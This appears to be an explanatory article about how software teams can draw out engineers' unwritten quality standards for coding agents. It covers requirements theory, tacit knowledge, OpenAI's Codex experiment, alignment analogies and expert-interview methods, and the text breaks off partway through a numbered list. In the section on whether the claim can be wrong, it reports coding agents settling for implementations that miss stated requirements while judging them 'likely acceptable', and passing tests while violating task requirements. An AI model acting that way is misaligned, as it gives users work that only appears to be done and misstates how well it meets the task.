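# Eliciting engineers' unwritten quality standards for coding agents, and what agents' mistakes reveal about them

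## What unwritten code standards are and how coding agents brought them to notice

Unwritten code standards are conditions that a software team applies to its code but has not recorded anywhere. Most teams record some standards in a style guide or a suite of automated tests, but experienced engineers judge code by many others, which often come to light only when somebody breaks them. Programming teams have always had this problem, but it became pressing in 2025 and 2026 as coding agents took over a growing share of the work. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps to finish a software task. It can be very good at programming in general and still lack access to a particular team's unwritten standards.

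Suppose a programmer at an online shop writes a function that fetches the day's exchange rates from another company's server, so that the shop can show prices in several currencies. The function returns the right numbers and passes every test. The programmer submits it as a pull request, a set of changes that colleagues review before merging it into the shared code, and a senior engineer rejects it. The call to the outside server has no timeout, so if that server stops responding, the shop's page will wait forever. The tests didn't catch this because their stand-in server always responds at once. The function also repeats work that a shared helper already does. It is in the page-drawing code, which this team keeps free of network calls. Its name begins with "get" where the rest of the code uses "fetch", and the engineer finds its loop ugly. These objections concern reliability, duplication,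 architecture, naming and taste, and nobody had written down the standards behind them.

Open-source reviewers judge contributions in much the same way. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), drawing on earlier research, reports that maintainers (the people who decide what enters a project) consider whether a contribution fits the project's conventions, design and architecture as well as whether it is correct. Reviewers treat agents' work the same way. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites Watanabe and colleagues, who found that pull requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needed revision mainly for bugs, documentation and project-specific standards.

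It is harder to establish how often agents' pull requests are rejected for breaking an unwritten standard. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by hand. About 36% showed a visible technical failure, such as a failing test, 31% failed for other reasons, and the researchers could not determine the reason for the remaining 33%. We cannot safely attribute the last two groups to unwritten standards. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected pull requests and found problems that included duplicates of existing work and features the maintainers did not want. Failing builds or tests accounted for 99 of the 600, and all other faults in the code itself for only 34. But these counts cannot show how often unwritten standards led to rejection, because a reviewer who closes a pull request without comment leaves no record of the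 standard behind the decision.

### Functional and non-functional requirements

Software engineers divide requirements into two kinds. Functional requirements concern what the software does, such as showing a price in euros. Non-functional requirements concern how it does its job, including how quickly, reliably and securely it runs, and how easily other programmers can change it.

The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 is the closest thing to an official list of such qualities. Its current edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), names nine characteristics of a product. The first is functional suitability, which is whether the functions meet users' stated and implied needs. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010* summarizes the other eight as performance efficiency (speed and use of resources), compatibility with other software, interaction capability (formerly usability), reliability,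 security, maintainability, flexibility (formerly portability) and safety. Because functional suitability includes implied needs, an unwritten requirement can be a functional one. For example, a customer who asks for prices in euros also wants two decimal places but will not think to mention it.

The distinction between functional and non-functional requirements is disputed. Martin Glinz's *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007) compared thirteen sources and found broad agreement about functional requirements but none about non-functional ones. Two of the sources, both engineering standards, did not define the term "non-functional requirement". One of Glinz's examples is a requirement that the system prevent unauthorized access to customer data, which is non-functional by every definition he collected. If it is reworded to say that the database grants access only to users who have given a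 valid name and password, it describes a behaviour and becomes functional, even though the team still wants the same thing.

Glinz's remedy was to classify a requirement by why somebody stated it, taking the first reason that fits: to specify behaviour or data (a functional requirement), to limit time, speed or volume (performance), to secure a particular quality such as reliability, or to restrict the solution in any other way (a constraint). A non-functional requirement is then "an attribute of or a constraint on a system", where attributes are performance and the particular qualities. The test works well on the exchange-rate example. "Every network call gives up after ten seconds" is a reliability requirement, although it is worded as a behaviour, because the team wants to keep a server that doesn't respond from stalling the shop.

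Glinz separated requirements on the project or the working process from all of these. Some of the rejections in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* fall into this category because the agent had not completed a legal formality, such as signing a contributor's licence agreement, that was unrelated to the properties of the code.

### House conventions and personal taste

Glinz's category of constraints is so wide that much of what engineers demand of one another would fall into it by default, so anyone writing standards down needs a finer division. A house convention settles a choice between alternatives that are about equally good, like "get" and "fetch". Another team could choose the opposite and lose nothing, because the benefit comes from everyone making the same choice. That uniformity does make code easier to maintain, so the line between conventions and non-functional requirements is blurred.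 Personal taste is a preference that one reviewer holds but the team would not enforce.

Most cases can be sorted by asking whether breaking the rule would also do harm in another team's code, and whether a second senior engineer on the same team would also reject the change. For the missing timeout, both answers are yes. For the function's name, the first answer is no and the second is yes. For the ugly loop, both are no. The rule that page-drawing code must never access the network is harder to sort, since plenty of sound programs don't follow it. It is a design constraint, a project-specific limit on how a problem may be solved, and a team usually adopts one for the sake of a quality such as maintainability.

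Practitioners often run these together. In *Harness engineering*, the OpenAI engineer Ryan Lopopolo (2026) describes a set of automatically enforced "taste invariants" that includes naming conventions, file size limits, a fixed log format and platform-specific reliability requirements, though the last of these have little to do with taste. The same mixture appears in the files of standing rules that engineers write for their agents. For *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) collected 91 such files, each from a different project at one large technology company, and sorted the rules into 15 kinds of expected behaviour. Naming appears under three of them: project conventions, code style, and readable and maintainable code. The files often didn't mention functional correctness, presumably because the engineers took it for granted.

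### Tacit knowledge and how newcomers acquire it

Some standards are unwritten because nobody has found the time to write them down, and others because they are hard to put into words. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses reliably without having stated it, and perhaps without being able to. The term comes from the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognise a familiar face among thousands but cannot say how. Polanyi had suggested why in a 1962 article: people can report what they attend to, but are unsure or ignorant of the things they rely on while attending to something else. A reviewer who feels that a change will cause trouble is thinking about the trouble, not the details in the code that gave her the feeling, so she may name the wrong details if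 a colleague presses her.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that Polanyi grouped together as tacit. Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated simply because someone is keeping it secret or an expert hasn't realised that the other person needs to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, as in riding a bicycle. Both kinds could in principle be made explicit. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and Collins sees no present prospect of making it explicit. In his example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the baking, but the judgement of how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on the society that eats it.

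The timeout rule is plainly relational, because the senior engineer will tell you what it is if you ask. Knowing whether a clever piece of general-purpose code is worth its complexity in this codebase, with these colleagues, may well be collective. Collins points out that the two kinds look alike from the outside, because until somebody states the knowledge, a newcomer can get either kind only by dealing with the people who have it.

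Human newcomers learn a team's unwritten standards on the job. Dong and colleagues interviewed 15 experienced engineers, who expected junior developers to learn by asking questions, watching how the team works and acting on code review comments. One described team norms about coding patterns that a person picks up over time or from senior people. Another recalled a technical lead who used a review to point him to the company's C++ guide. Newcomers also learn in meetings which trade-offs their seniors think are worth arguing about, and they learn the value of timeouts more thoroughly from one night of restarting a stalled server than from a style guide. Learning this way is slow, and one interviewee remarked that when people leave, the team loses what they knew.

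### What a coding agent can and cannot see

A language model takes in text and produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model receives the task and any standing instructions, then responds with an action, such as searching the code for a word, opening a file, changing certain lines or running the tests. A program around the model carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model produces the next action based on all the text so far. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is everything around the model that shapes its work, including instructions, tools, checks and review.

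Such an agent's training covers general software engineering practice, including the use of timeouts. The agent can also draw on the repository, where the project's files are stored, and on whatever its tools return. Files and tool results must pass through the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Early instructions can drop out of this window in a long session, according to AI Engineer's *Harness Engineering*, a written summary of a talk by Lopopolo.

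According to Lopopolo, an agent has no access to shared documents, chat threads or what is in people's heads. He compares it to a new hire who joins three months after the team agreed on an architectural pattern in a chat discussion. The comparison fits only at first, because within a month the new hire has asked colleagues questions, attended meetings and had code sent back, while the agent starts its next task with the same text unless someone has changed it. The engineers Dong and colleagues interviewed likewise expected an agent to improve only through better instructions from its user, and one wished it could learn from the 1,500 changes he had reviewed.

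Some of what an agent can't see is only a matter of access. A team can connect an agent to its chat archive, and Lopopolo calls his agent into chat threads. But no connection can supply what nobody has typed, and people don't type much of it in advance. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, watched 19 Microsoft developers use an agent on 33 open issues in repositories they had contributed to before. The developers supplied expert knowledge that was not in the issue or the surrounding files in 49% of the prompts that asked for new code and 65% of those that asked for a correction. The gap was wider for the 12 participants in managerial roles, at 45% against 75%. *Sharp Tools* compares this to how good managers leave the details to the engineer and comment afterwards. The figures are equally consistent with people recalling a standard most easily when they see it broken. The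 model was an early one by present standards and most participants were new to such tools, but the figures reflect the developers' habits more than the agent's abilities.

### OpenAI's experiment

Much of the recent attention to the problem goes back to an experiment at OpenAI. Lopopolo's team there develops new products for Frontier, the company's platform for deploying agents in businesses. He ruled that nobody would write code by hand, and that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would write all of it, including tests, documentation and internal tools. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), a vendor's summary of a later interview, dates the rule to June 2025. The first commit to an empty repository followed in late August.

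Five months later, Lopopolo reports, the repository held about a million lines of code and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team started with three engineers and has since grown to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI used the product, a desktop application. Lopopolo puts the average at 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. (Tessl gives 3.5 per week, which cannot be right for these months, because even seven engineers working from the first day would have merged fewer than 550 at that rate.) He also estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, though nobody built the product by hand for comparison.

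In the April 2026 Latent Space interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said that for the first month and a half the work went ten times slower than if he had done it himself. In his article, he blames an "underspecified" environment, in which the agent lacked the tools, abstractions and internal structure it needed, and denies that Codex was incapable. But in the interview he called the first model "obviously much less capable" than its successors, and recalled that when GPT-5.2 arrived over the winter holiday, output rose to between five and ten pull requests per engineer per day with no other work on the repository. Better models evidently account for some of the improvement that he credits in the article to a better environment.

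The ban on hand-written code matters more to the study of unwritten standards than the speed does. An engineer who spots a missing timeout in a colleague's work can add it without saying anything, but Lopopolo's engineers had to put the objection into words before anything would change. The repository also had no older, human-written code for the agent to imitate, so anything the engineers wanted beyond general good practice existed at first only in their heads. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". When the agent failed at something, they asked what was missing and how to make it "legible and enforceable for the agent".

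The timeout example came from a real case, which Lopopolo described to Latent Space. An alarm went off because a network call had no timeout. He told Codex to add one and, in the same message, to update the team's reliability documentation to require timeouts on all network calls. Over the months, such corrections accumulated in documents and automatic checks. Tessl reports him saying that new engineers, who worked on the code only through Codex, made the team faster within two weeks of arriving. He also told Latent Space that the repository was new and that nobody should assume the method applies generally.

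In the same interview, Lopopolo said he thought the article had not made clear why the team used documents, tests and reviewer agents (models that judge a proposed change against stated standards). They all served to draw out what his engineers think good code looks like, or what they would coach a new hire to do. The team paid attention to the agent's mistakes for the same reason. A mistake, he said, is code "misaligned with some as yet not written down, non-functional requirement". When the hosts asked whether people online had misunderstood the article, he replied that someone there had literally said this and that he had agreed.

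The remark comes from a podcast, and it is narrower than the practice it describes. The February article never mentions non-functional requirements, and it describes engineers looking for whatever is missing, including tools and guardrails as well as documentation. A team that groups naming rules and reliability rules under "taste" probably also uses "non-functional requirement" more broadly than Glinz did, to mean something closer to a quality standard. A quality standard is any condition, written or not, that code must meet for the team to accept it.

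## Why an agent's mistake may point to a requirement nobody wrote down

Lopopolo claimed that an agent's mistake is code misaligned with an unwritten requirement. He gave no argument for this, but one is easy to supply. Let W be the set of programs that satisfy everything the team has written down for a task, including the task description, instruction files, tests and automatic checks. Let A be the set of programs the team would accept. If the team enforces everything it has written, A lies inside W. If it also applies unwritten standards, A is smaller than W.

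Suppose an agent follows its instructions faithfully. Its program is then in W, but nothing written ensures that it is also in A. If the team rejects the program, the written requirements are incomplete, because a complete set would have excluded it. The online shop's exchange-rate function, for example, broke no written rule, but the senior engineer still rejected it.

The argument works only if the program satisfies every written requirement and the rejection reflects the team's standard rather than one reviewer's taste or mood. It doesn't depend on how agents work, so a human contractor's program would prove the same gap. It also doesn't show that the missing requirement is non-functional, as Lopopolo describes it. Acceptance doesn't prove that the written requirements are complete, because an accepted program may be in A by luck.

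Benchmarks for coding agents contain some clear cases, because hidden tests take the reviewer's place. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task from the Django web framework whose tests require the literal return value "0-0-0". The task description never mentions this value, and none of the fifteen attempts succeeded. Another task, which the paper takes from an OpenAI audit, asks for Python type hints to appear in diagrams. Its tests import a helper function by a name the description doesn't give, so a program can do everything the description asks and still fail. The benchmark's owners could add "0-0-0" to the Django task's description or drop the test. A team can likewise write down its unstated standard or drop it, and if the team keeps rejecting sound programs, it may be better to drop it.

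It is not always clear which programs belong in W. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) define similar nested sets in *TESTJACK* to audit benchmarks. They divide a task's requirements into those the description states and those that follow from the description combined with the repository's documented behaviour. They separate both from the reference solution's incidental choices, which agents shouldn't be required to match. But they admit that when a description is vague, it can be unclear whether the agent or the description is at fault. In one of their examples, the description says that output must go to a file whose name follows a colon, but doesn't mention file names that contain colons. The reference solution handles such names and many agents' programs don't. Whether those programs are in W depends on how much we expect a sensible reader to infer.

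### Why agents produce code the team rejects

Lopopolo explained why agents end up outside A in a conference talk transcribed in Tessl's *AI Native DevCon 2026 London* (2026). He said that training has shown agents "every possible permutation of every possible choice" that goes into producing good software, but the team has to tell them which choices it makes. Someone trying out a data model in a notebook rightly makes different choices from someone adding a new kind of index to a database, and the same agent may do both jobs on the same day. He told Latent Space that a reviewer agent that reads the team's documentation helps "narrow the acceptable universe of the code", which amounts to shrinking W towards A.

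The explanation needs qualifying because agents don't choose evenly among the programs in W. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models systematically favor certain libraries and languages. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to add a feature to a small web application. Each task allowed two equally correct implementations, such as returning an identifier as a number or as text. When the researchers removed all relevant examples from the code, the four agents preferred the same implementation in all six pairs tested.

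An agent's mistakes reveal only the standards that its habits violate. When the agent happens to meet a standard without being told, that standard stays hidden, perhaps until the team changes models. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), which studied instructions to language models in general, found that after a model update, performance got worse almost twice as often on unstated requirements as on stated ones. A team could easily blame the new model for the resulting failures, when the old model had been meeting an unwritten standard by accident.

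Models also learn design choices better than the reasons for them. The software engineering researcher Mary Shaw distinguishes implicit context, which one could in principle infer from other information, from tacit context. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) argues that both kinds leave only faint traces in the records models learn from. It cites papers from a 2026 software architecture conference that used AI to reconstruct designs from code. These reconstructions largely recovered the modules and dependencies but largely failed to recover the abstractions that had led to them. If she is right, an agent may be able to describe both sides of a design choice very well and still have little evidence of why a particular team chose one of them.

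### The odds of meeting every unwritten requirement

An agent can guess most unwritten requirements correctly and still produce mostly unacceptable work. Suppose that 20 unwritten requirements apply to a change and that the agent meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The team will reject nearly two thirds of the changes, although the average change misses only one requirement. With 50 requirements, the chance falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the team writes down ten of the 20 and the agent then always meets those, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To reach 90% with all 20 unwritten, the agent would have to meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

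The 95% figure is only an assumption, and real rates are uneven. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases, but leaving a requirement unstated lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case. For independent requirements with a given average rate, the chance of meeting all of them is highest when the rates are equal. If the agent always meets 18 of the 20 requirements and meets the other two half the time, the average is still 95%, but only a quarter of the changes are acceptable.

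The assumption that failures are independent is shakier. An agent that mistakes production code for a prototype will probably leave out timeouts, retries and logging together. For this reason *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which concerns errors in industrial uses of language models, treats the multiplication as an aid to intuition, not a precise bound. The paper adds that clustered errors can make a wholly correct result less likely than the formula predicts. That can happen only if the shared cause also lowers the rate at which the agent meets individual requirements. If that rate stays at 95%, clustering makes a wholly correct result more likely, because the failures are concentrated in fewer changes. If the 20 requirements formed four independent groups of five, and those in each group were always met or missed together, 81% of changes would be acceptable (0.95⁴). If all 20 always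 failed together, the figure would be 95%. If no two failures ever occurred in the same change, every change would miss exactly one requirement and none would be acceptable.

An agent is most likely to meet a standard when it can see nearby code that follows it. Zhu and colleagues rewrote all the existing endpoints (the addresses at which the application answers requests) to use an alternative to the implementation the agents preferred. The agents then followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials. At that rate, an agent would meet 20 independent requirements in about 95% of changes and 50 of them in 87%. These conditions were favourable, since the repository was small, its endpoints all used the alternative, and the task told the agents to follow the repository's conventions. In other trials, the three files closest to the task used one implementation and the three files for a neighbouring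 feature used another. The agents adopted the alternative in 96% of trials when the closest files contained it and in 4% when only the neighbouring ones did. An agent could therefore ignore a standard that a team follows almost everywhere because three old files near the task don't follow it.

Some requirements are in the code but hard to see. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent moved an old system to new technology and carried over the rules stated outright in the code, such as input checks. It missed others that depended on optional parameters or configuration. One of these barred users from deleting certain codes, and part of the list of protected codes came from a setting the program loaded from a database at startup.

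### One mistake, many possible rules

A rejected program proves that a requirement is missing, but it doesn't identify the requirement. Suppose that the online shop's agent rewrites the exchange-rate function, this time with a timeout:

```python
def fetch_rate(currency):
    try:
        reply = requests.get(RATES_URL + currency, timeout=10)
        return reply.json()["rate"]
    except Exception:
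        return 1.0
```

A coding agent writes a function that looks up exchange rates for a shop and returns a rate of 1 if anything goes wrong. The shop could then sell a 10,000-yen kettle for 10,000 euros, or make the reverse error with an item priced in euros. A senior engineer rejects the function with the comment "we don't do this here". At least three rules would explain the rejection: catch only the errors you expect; never replace a failed lookup with a default value; never show a price based on a guessed exchange rate. All three rule out this function, but a program the agent writes later could follow one of them and break another.

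| The agent's next program | Catch only expected errors | No default values after a failed lookup | No guessed exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches only network errors, then returns a rate of 1 | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Catches only network errors, then shows a grey box in place of a product photo | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| Catches every error, then displays "price unavailable" | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

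If the team records the rule about expected errors, the agent can keep guessing exchange rates without breaking it. If the team records the rule about default values, the agent will stop showing grey boxes, even though nobody minded them.

If W contained only ten programs, there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible versions of A, since the team might accept or reject each program. Rejecting one program rules out the half of those versions that include it, leaving 512. Anything else the team learns from the mistake comes from the reviewer's explanation, from other cases or from what engineers already believe about good code.

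Explanations narrow the choice only somewhat. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026), which extracts design constraints from projects' histories, notes that one review comment can address performance, modularity and consistency together. The same concern may also be spread over several comments, and the reason for a decision may be recorded elsewhere.

Lopopolo made a choice of this kind when he required timeouts on all network calls. The alarm that prompted his rule was equally consistent with a rule covering only calls to outside companies, a rule that every call must go through a shared function with a built-in timeout, or a rule that no page may wait more than a few seconds for anything. One of the Latent Space hosts immediately worried that making a correction permanent everywhere ignores exceptions. For example, a program that listens for messages over a permanently open connection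 may need to wait for hours. Lopopolo's rule was a sensible guess by an experienced engineer, but the alarm alone did not justify it.

*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (Castle and Rubeck, 2026) describes a procedure for checking whether an agent's mistake reveals a missing rule. The team keeps its rules in a document called a sketch. When an expert rejects an agent's result, someone checks whether the sketch already contains the right rule. If it does, the agent repairs the code and the sketch stays unchanged. Otherwise, a human operator approves the corrected result along with the "minimum general rule" that the case supports. In a trial on a small synthetic application, 8 of 14 prepared cases led to a change in the sketch, and reviewers rejected some proposed rules as premature. Code that an agent rebuilt from the finished sketch then handled 17 of 21 unseen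 cases correctly, compared with 14 for code developed by replaying the accepted examples. The difference is only three cases, from one run with one model, but it is in the direction one would expect if a well-chosen rule carries more information than the mistake that prompted it.

### The same problem in alignment theory

Researchers on AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, met this problem well before coding agents were in wide use, and one way they describe it comes from economics. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties must do in every situation that could arise. Practically all contracts are incomplete, and law and custom fill the gaps. A caterer who agrees to serve dinner at eight knows that the fish must be fresh even if the contract doesn't say so, and if he disputes it, a court will read the term into the contract.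 The instructions people give to an AI system are incomplete in the same way, but the system can fill the gaps as people would only if it has access to the same customs, and a coding agent lacks the team's local ones.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give a mathematical version. Their example is a robot whose designer, Alice, writes a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour. She gives points for reaching a target and for preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't mention lava because there is none where she tests the robot. A robot that takes the formula literally will later drive straight through lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the formula as evidence of what Alice wants, and read it in the light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it:

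P(written formula | true wishes) ∝ exp(β · w\* · φ)

w\* is a list of weights for what Alice truly cares about, with one entry each for grass, dirt, lava and so on. φ lists how much of each the robot meets on average if it obeys the written formula in Alice's test environment, and β measures how good she is at writing formulas. Multiplying w\* by φ means multiplying each weight by the matching amount and adding up the results. The test environment has no lava, so the amount of lava is zero and its weight doesn't affect the total. Alice would have been equally likely to write the same formula whether she dreads lava or doesn't care about it, so the robot can't infer which is true from her leaving lava out. In simulations, a robot that reasoned this way and planned cautiously went around the lava.

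The missing timeout is a similar case. The stand-in server in the shop's tests never hung, so a programmer who insisted on timeouts would have written the same tests as one who had never heard of them. An agent that concludes from passing tests that timeouts are optional makes the literal robot's error. The remedy is harder to apply here because the robot only had to be uncertain about a short list of possible wishes. There is no such list of what a software team might care about, and an agent that stopped to ask about everything would never finish.

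The state in which people have left the world is also evidence of what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that must cross a room with a vase in it. Nobody has told the robot to avoid breaking the vase, but someone has been living in the room and the vase is still intact, which would be unlikely if she hadn't been careful. The paper's algorithm considers how a person could have brought about the present state and looks for the preferences that make that state most likely. The paper links this to an old difficulty in AI called the frame problem. A task description has to cover what should stay the same as well as what should change, and people tend to forget to say what should stay the same.

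Existing code is the same sort of evidence, which helps explain why agents do well to imitate it, but it has the same limits. When Shah and colleagues moved the vase to a corner where the person would never have walked, its survival no longer showed that she valued it, and the robot broke it. (The robot knew where she had started; when it was unsure of this, it spared the vase.) Similarly, an agent that finds no network calls in the shop's page-drawing code can't tell whether the team forbids them or has never needed one. In another of their examples, a person has put a battery into a toy train, and the robot can hardly tell whether the person wants to keep the train running or get rid of batteries. Code is often just as ambiguous about why programmers did what they did.

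The method also assumes that people shaped the robot's environment. Agents wrote the code in Lopopolo's repository, so its patterns reflected the agents' habits except where an engineer had objected. His team may have had so much to write down partly because it had given up this source of evidence.

### Whether the claim can be wrong

A sceptic could reply that Lopopolo's claim can't be proved wrong only because it says nothing, since for any program a team rejects, someone can afterwards state a requirement that it violates. If an agent calls a function that doesn't exist, the unwritten requirement was to call only real functions, and if it ignores a rule in its instruction file, the unwritten requirement was to take that rule seriously. Used this way, "unwritten requirement" renames the mistake without explaining it.

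The argument from W and A avoids this emptiness because it applies only to programs that satisfy every written requirement. Agents also produce programs that don't. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that considered an implementation meeting a stated requirement, then settled for one that did not, calling it "likely acceptable" in its reasoning. That implementation failed two of the 69 tests. According to *ContextCov* (2026), agents break documented rules for at least two reasons: they don't attend to the rule, or they give priority to common patterns in the surrounding code or to finishing the task. When Yao and colleagues re-examined 4,487 programs that had passed their benchmarks' tests, they found that 34.4% violated a requirement of the task itself.

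So the claim is false for mistakes in general, but true almost by definition for mistakes inside W. It remains an open question how many of an agent's mistakes fall inside W, and whether a particular missing sentence caused a particular mistake. A team may still find it useful to suspect a missing requirement first, because it can fix that itself. But if it never considers other causes, it will keep adding rules even when the agent already had the rule and didn't follow it.

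To make the claim testable, a team has to decide in advance what counts as written. It might count only text that the agent could have read before it started, or it might also count patterns in the code. This choice can determine whether a requirement counts as unwritten, as with the deletion rule buried in a database setting. Someone must then state the missing requirement precisely enough that it forbids some programs and allows others, and a second engineer who hasn't seen the mistake should agree that the team would enforce it. If the claim is right, the mistake should become much rarer when the agent tries the task again with the new sentence, and it should also become rarer in other tasks to which the sentence applies. The team should also test what happens if it merely repeats a rule that the agent already had, because any reminder might make an agent more careful.

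Zhu and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They chose a target implementation that nothing in the repository supported, and without guidance two agents produced it in none of 60 trials. With a written rule that named the target and gave it priority over the existing code, the agents produced it in working code in 59 of 60. In four open-source repositories, a rule in the agent's instruction file raised the figure from none of 120 to 117. A missing sentence caused nearly every failure in these trials, but the researchers had designed them that way. A team that has rejected a real change has to rerun the task to find out whether a missing sentence caused the mistake.

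## Interviewing senior engineers about what good code looks like

The quickest way to find out which standard a rejected change broke is to ask the engineer who rejected it. An interview can also bring out standards that no agent has broken yet. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) observes that people find it hard to know when and how to pass such knowledge to an agent, and an interview at least sets aside time for it. But an interviewer who asks the wrong questions can easily get only platitudes.

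"What are our standards?" is a poor question because engineers tend to answer it with principles that any team would endorse. Some of the rule files that Dong and colleagues collected mix useful project rules with such principles, including "Don't Repeat Yourself" and a reminder that somebody else will have to read and maintain the code. Models have already seen this advice many times in training, and an agent can't use it to work out which of two sound designs the team would reject.

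Senior engineers have trouble recalling their standards without code in front of them. According to *Encoding Team Standards* (Garg, 2026), a senior engineer reviewing code recognises almost at once that the error handling is incomplete or an abstraction premature, without working through a checklist, and can explain why if asked. People also leave out standards that don't sound respectable. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the downtown buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, no pilot would take off until after lunch. The rule was valuable, but nobody would have allowed it into an official procedure. A senior engineer may likewise read any change to the discount code twice because she has misjudged it before, without thinking of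 this as a standard.

General words also hide disagreement. Engineers on a team may all agree that code should be robust and still disagree about whether to merge a particular function. An interviewer can show them the function and ask each of them whether they would merge it and why.

### Choosing the engineers and preparing

Length of service is an unreliable guide to whom to interview. Hoffman adapts the ranks of the medieval craft guilds. A journeyman works reliably without supervision, while an expert also handles rare and difficult cases and is highly regarded by other experts. He recommends judging expertise by more than one method, such as career history, performance measures and colleagues' ratings. *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases for improving clinical decision support* selected doctors who had a specialist qualification and five years of full-time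 practice, and whose peers had named them as experts. A software team can ask each engineer, "Whose review would you want on a risky change?" The team should also interview someone who is on call at night, since that person knows which faults matter in production.

Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997), in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, recommend interviewing three to five experts. *Insights on Public Health Professionals Non-technical Skills in an Emergency Response* reports that interviews usually bring up little new after the first five or six. Neither figure comes from software, and both must depend on how readily people recall what they know. If each engineer has a 40% chance of mentioning a given standard, three interviews will bring it up 78% of the time and five will do so 92% of the time. If the chance is only 10%, five interviews will miss it more often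 than not.

The interviewer should first read what the team has already written down, including its style guide, instruction files and automatic checks. Hoffman prepared the same way before questioning experts who interpreted aerial photographs, to avoid wasting their time on questions like "What is limestone?" The interviewer should then collect perhaps ten recent changes that a reviewer rejected or sent back, some of them written by agents, along with a few that were approved easily, because a standard also has to let good code pass.

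It helps if the interviewer is a programmer. Militello and colleagues had graduate students interview firefighters and naval electronic warfare technicians, then write training objectives based on what they had learned. An experienced firefighter rated 92% of the firefighting objectives accurate, but a technician rated 54% of the electronic warfare ones accurate. The researchers suspected that the students had struggled with the technical vocabulary, and the technicians who rated the material could sometimes tell what a student had meant to write.

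### Garg's questions

Garg, a principal engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, proposes five questions for a team's senior engineers. The examples in the table are invented answers from the online shop. Garg doesn't say what the answers to the last question should become, so that entry follows Habitat Thinking's *Surfacing Tacit Knowledge*, a tutorial for a Claude Code add-on that reuses his questions.

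| Question | Example of an answer | What the answer becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Which architectural decisions should never be left to individual judgement? | Page-drawing code makes no network calls | A constraint on new code |
| Which conventions do you correct most often in generated code? | Names begin with "fetch", not "get" | A convention check |
| Which security checks do you apply instinctively? | Only the customer who placed an order can open it | An item in the threat model, the list of attacks the team guards against |
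| What makes you reject a change immediately? | A network call has no timeout | A critical check |
| What separates a clean refactoring from an over-engineered one? | No shared helper until three places need it | A style preference |

These questions work better than "what are our standards?" because several are about past events, such as corrections and rejections. The first and last are closer to the general question, so an interviewer should expect to follow them up by asking for specific cases. Habitat Thinking gives sample answers for a service that schedules air traffic. One is that the service must never wait for the program that validates flight plans, because validation can take eight seconds on a complex route. Another is that all stored times must be in UTC, because local times once caused phantom conflicts between flights. Both answers include a reason that an agent or a new engineer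 could apply to other code.

Sometimes an engineer can only say "it depends". The tutorial recommends asking what it depends on until the answer is something an observer could check, such as whether a flight plan is filed or already active. If nobody can give such an answer, the team saves the question for the next session.

The tutorial calls for about an hour from one or two senior engineers, and notes that a session brings out only what people consciously recall under the pressure of the questions. There is little evidence that the questions work. Garg reports that a less experienced developer who used the resulting instructions immediately caught a missing authorization check, which previously required a senior engineer to notice. But most general security checklists include authorization, so the developer might have caught it without the interviews.

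Garg also warns that very prescriptive instructions are brittle, and advises starting with a single instruction. He thinks a team of fifteen almost certainly needs the exercise but a team of five may not, because a small team can stay consistent through conversation. That reasoning is weaker when agents write much of the code, because those conversations don't reach the agents. Lopopolo's team had only three engineers when it began writing down its standards.

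### Two methods for asking about cases

Psychologists who study experts at work have two well-tested ways of questioning them about cases. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, extended an older technique for studying incidents by adding questions about the cues an expert noticed and how she judged whether a situation was typical. Applied to code review, the critical decision method goes roughly as follows:

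1. The engineer chooses a recent case in which her judgement made a difference, such as a change she rejected although every test passed.
2. She tells the story from beginning to end.
3. The interviewer draws up a timeline of what happened and what she noticed and thought at each point, and she corrects it.
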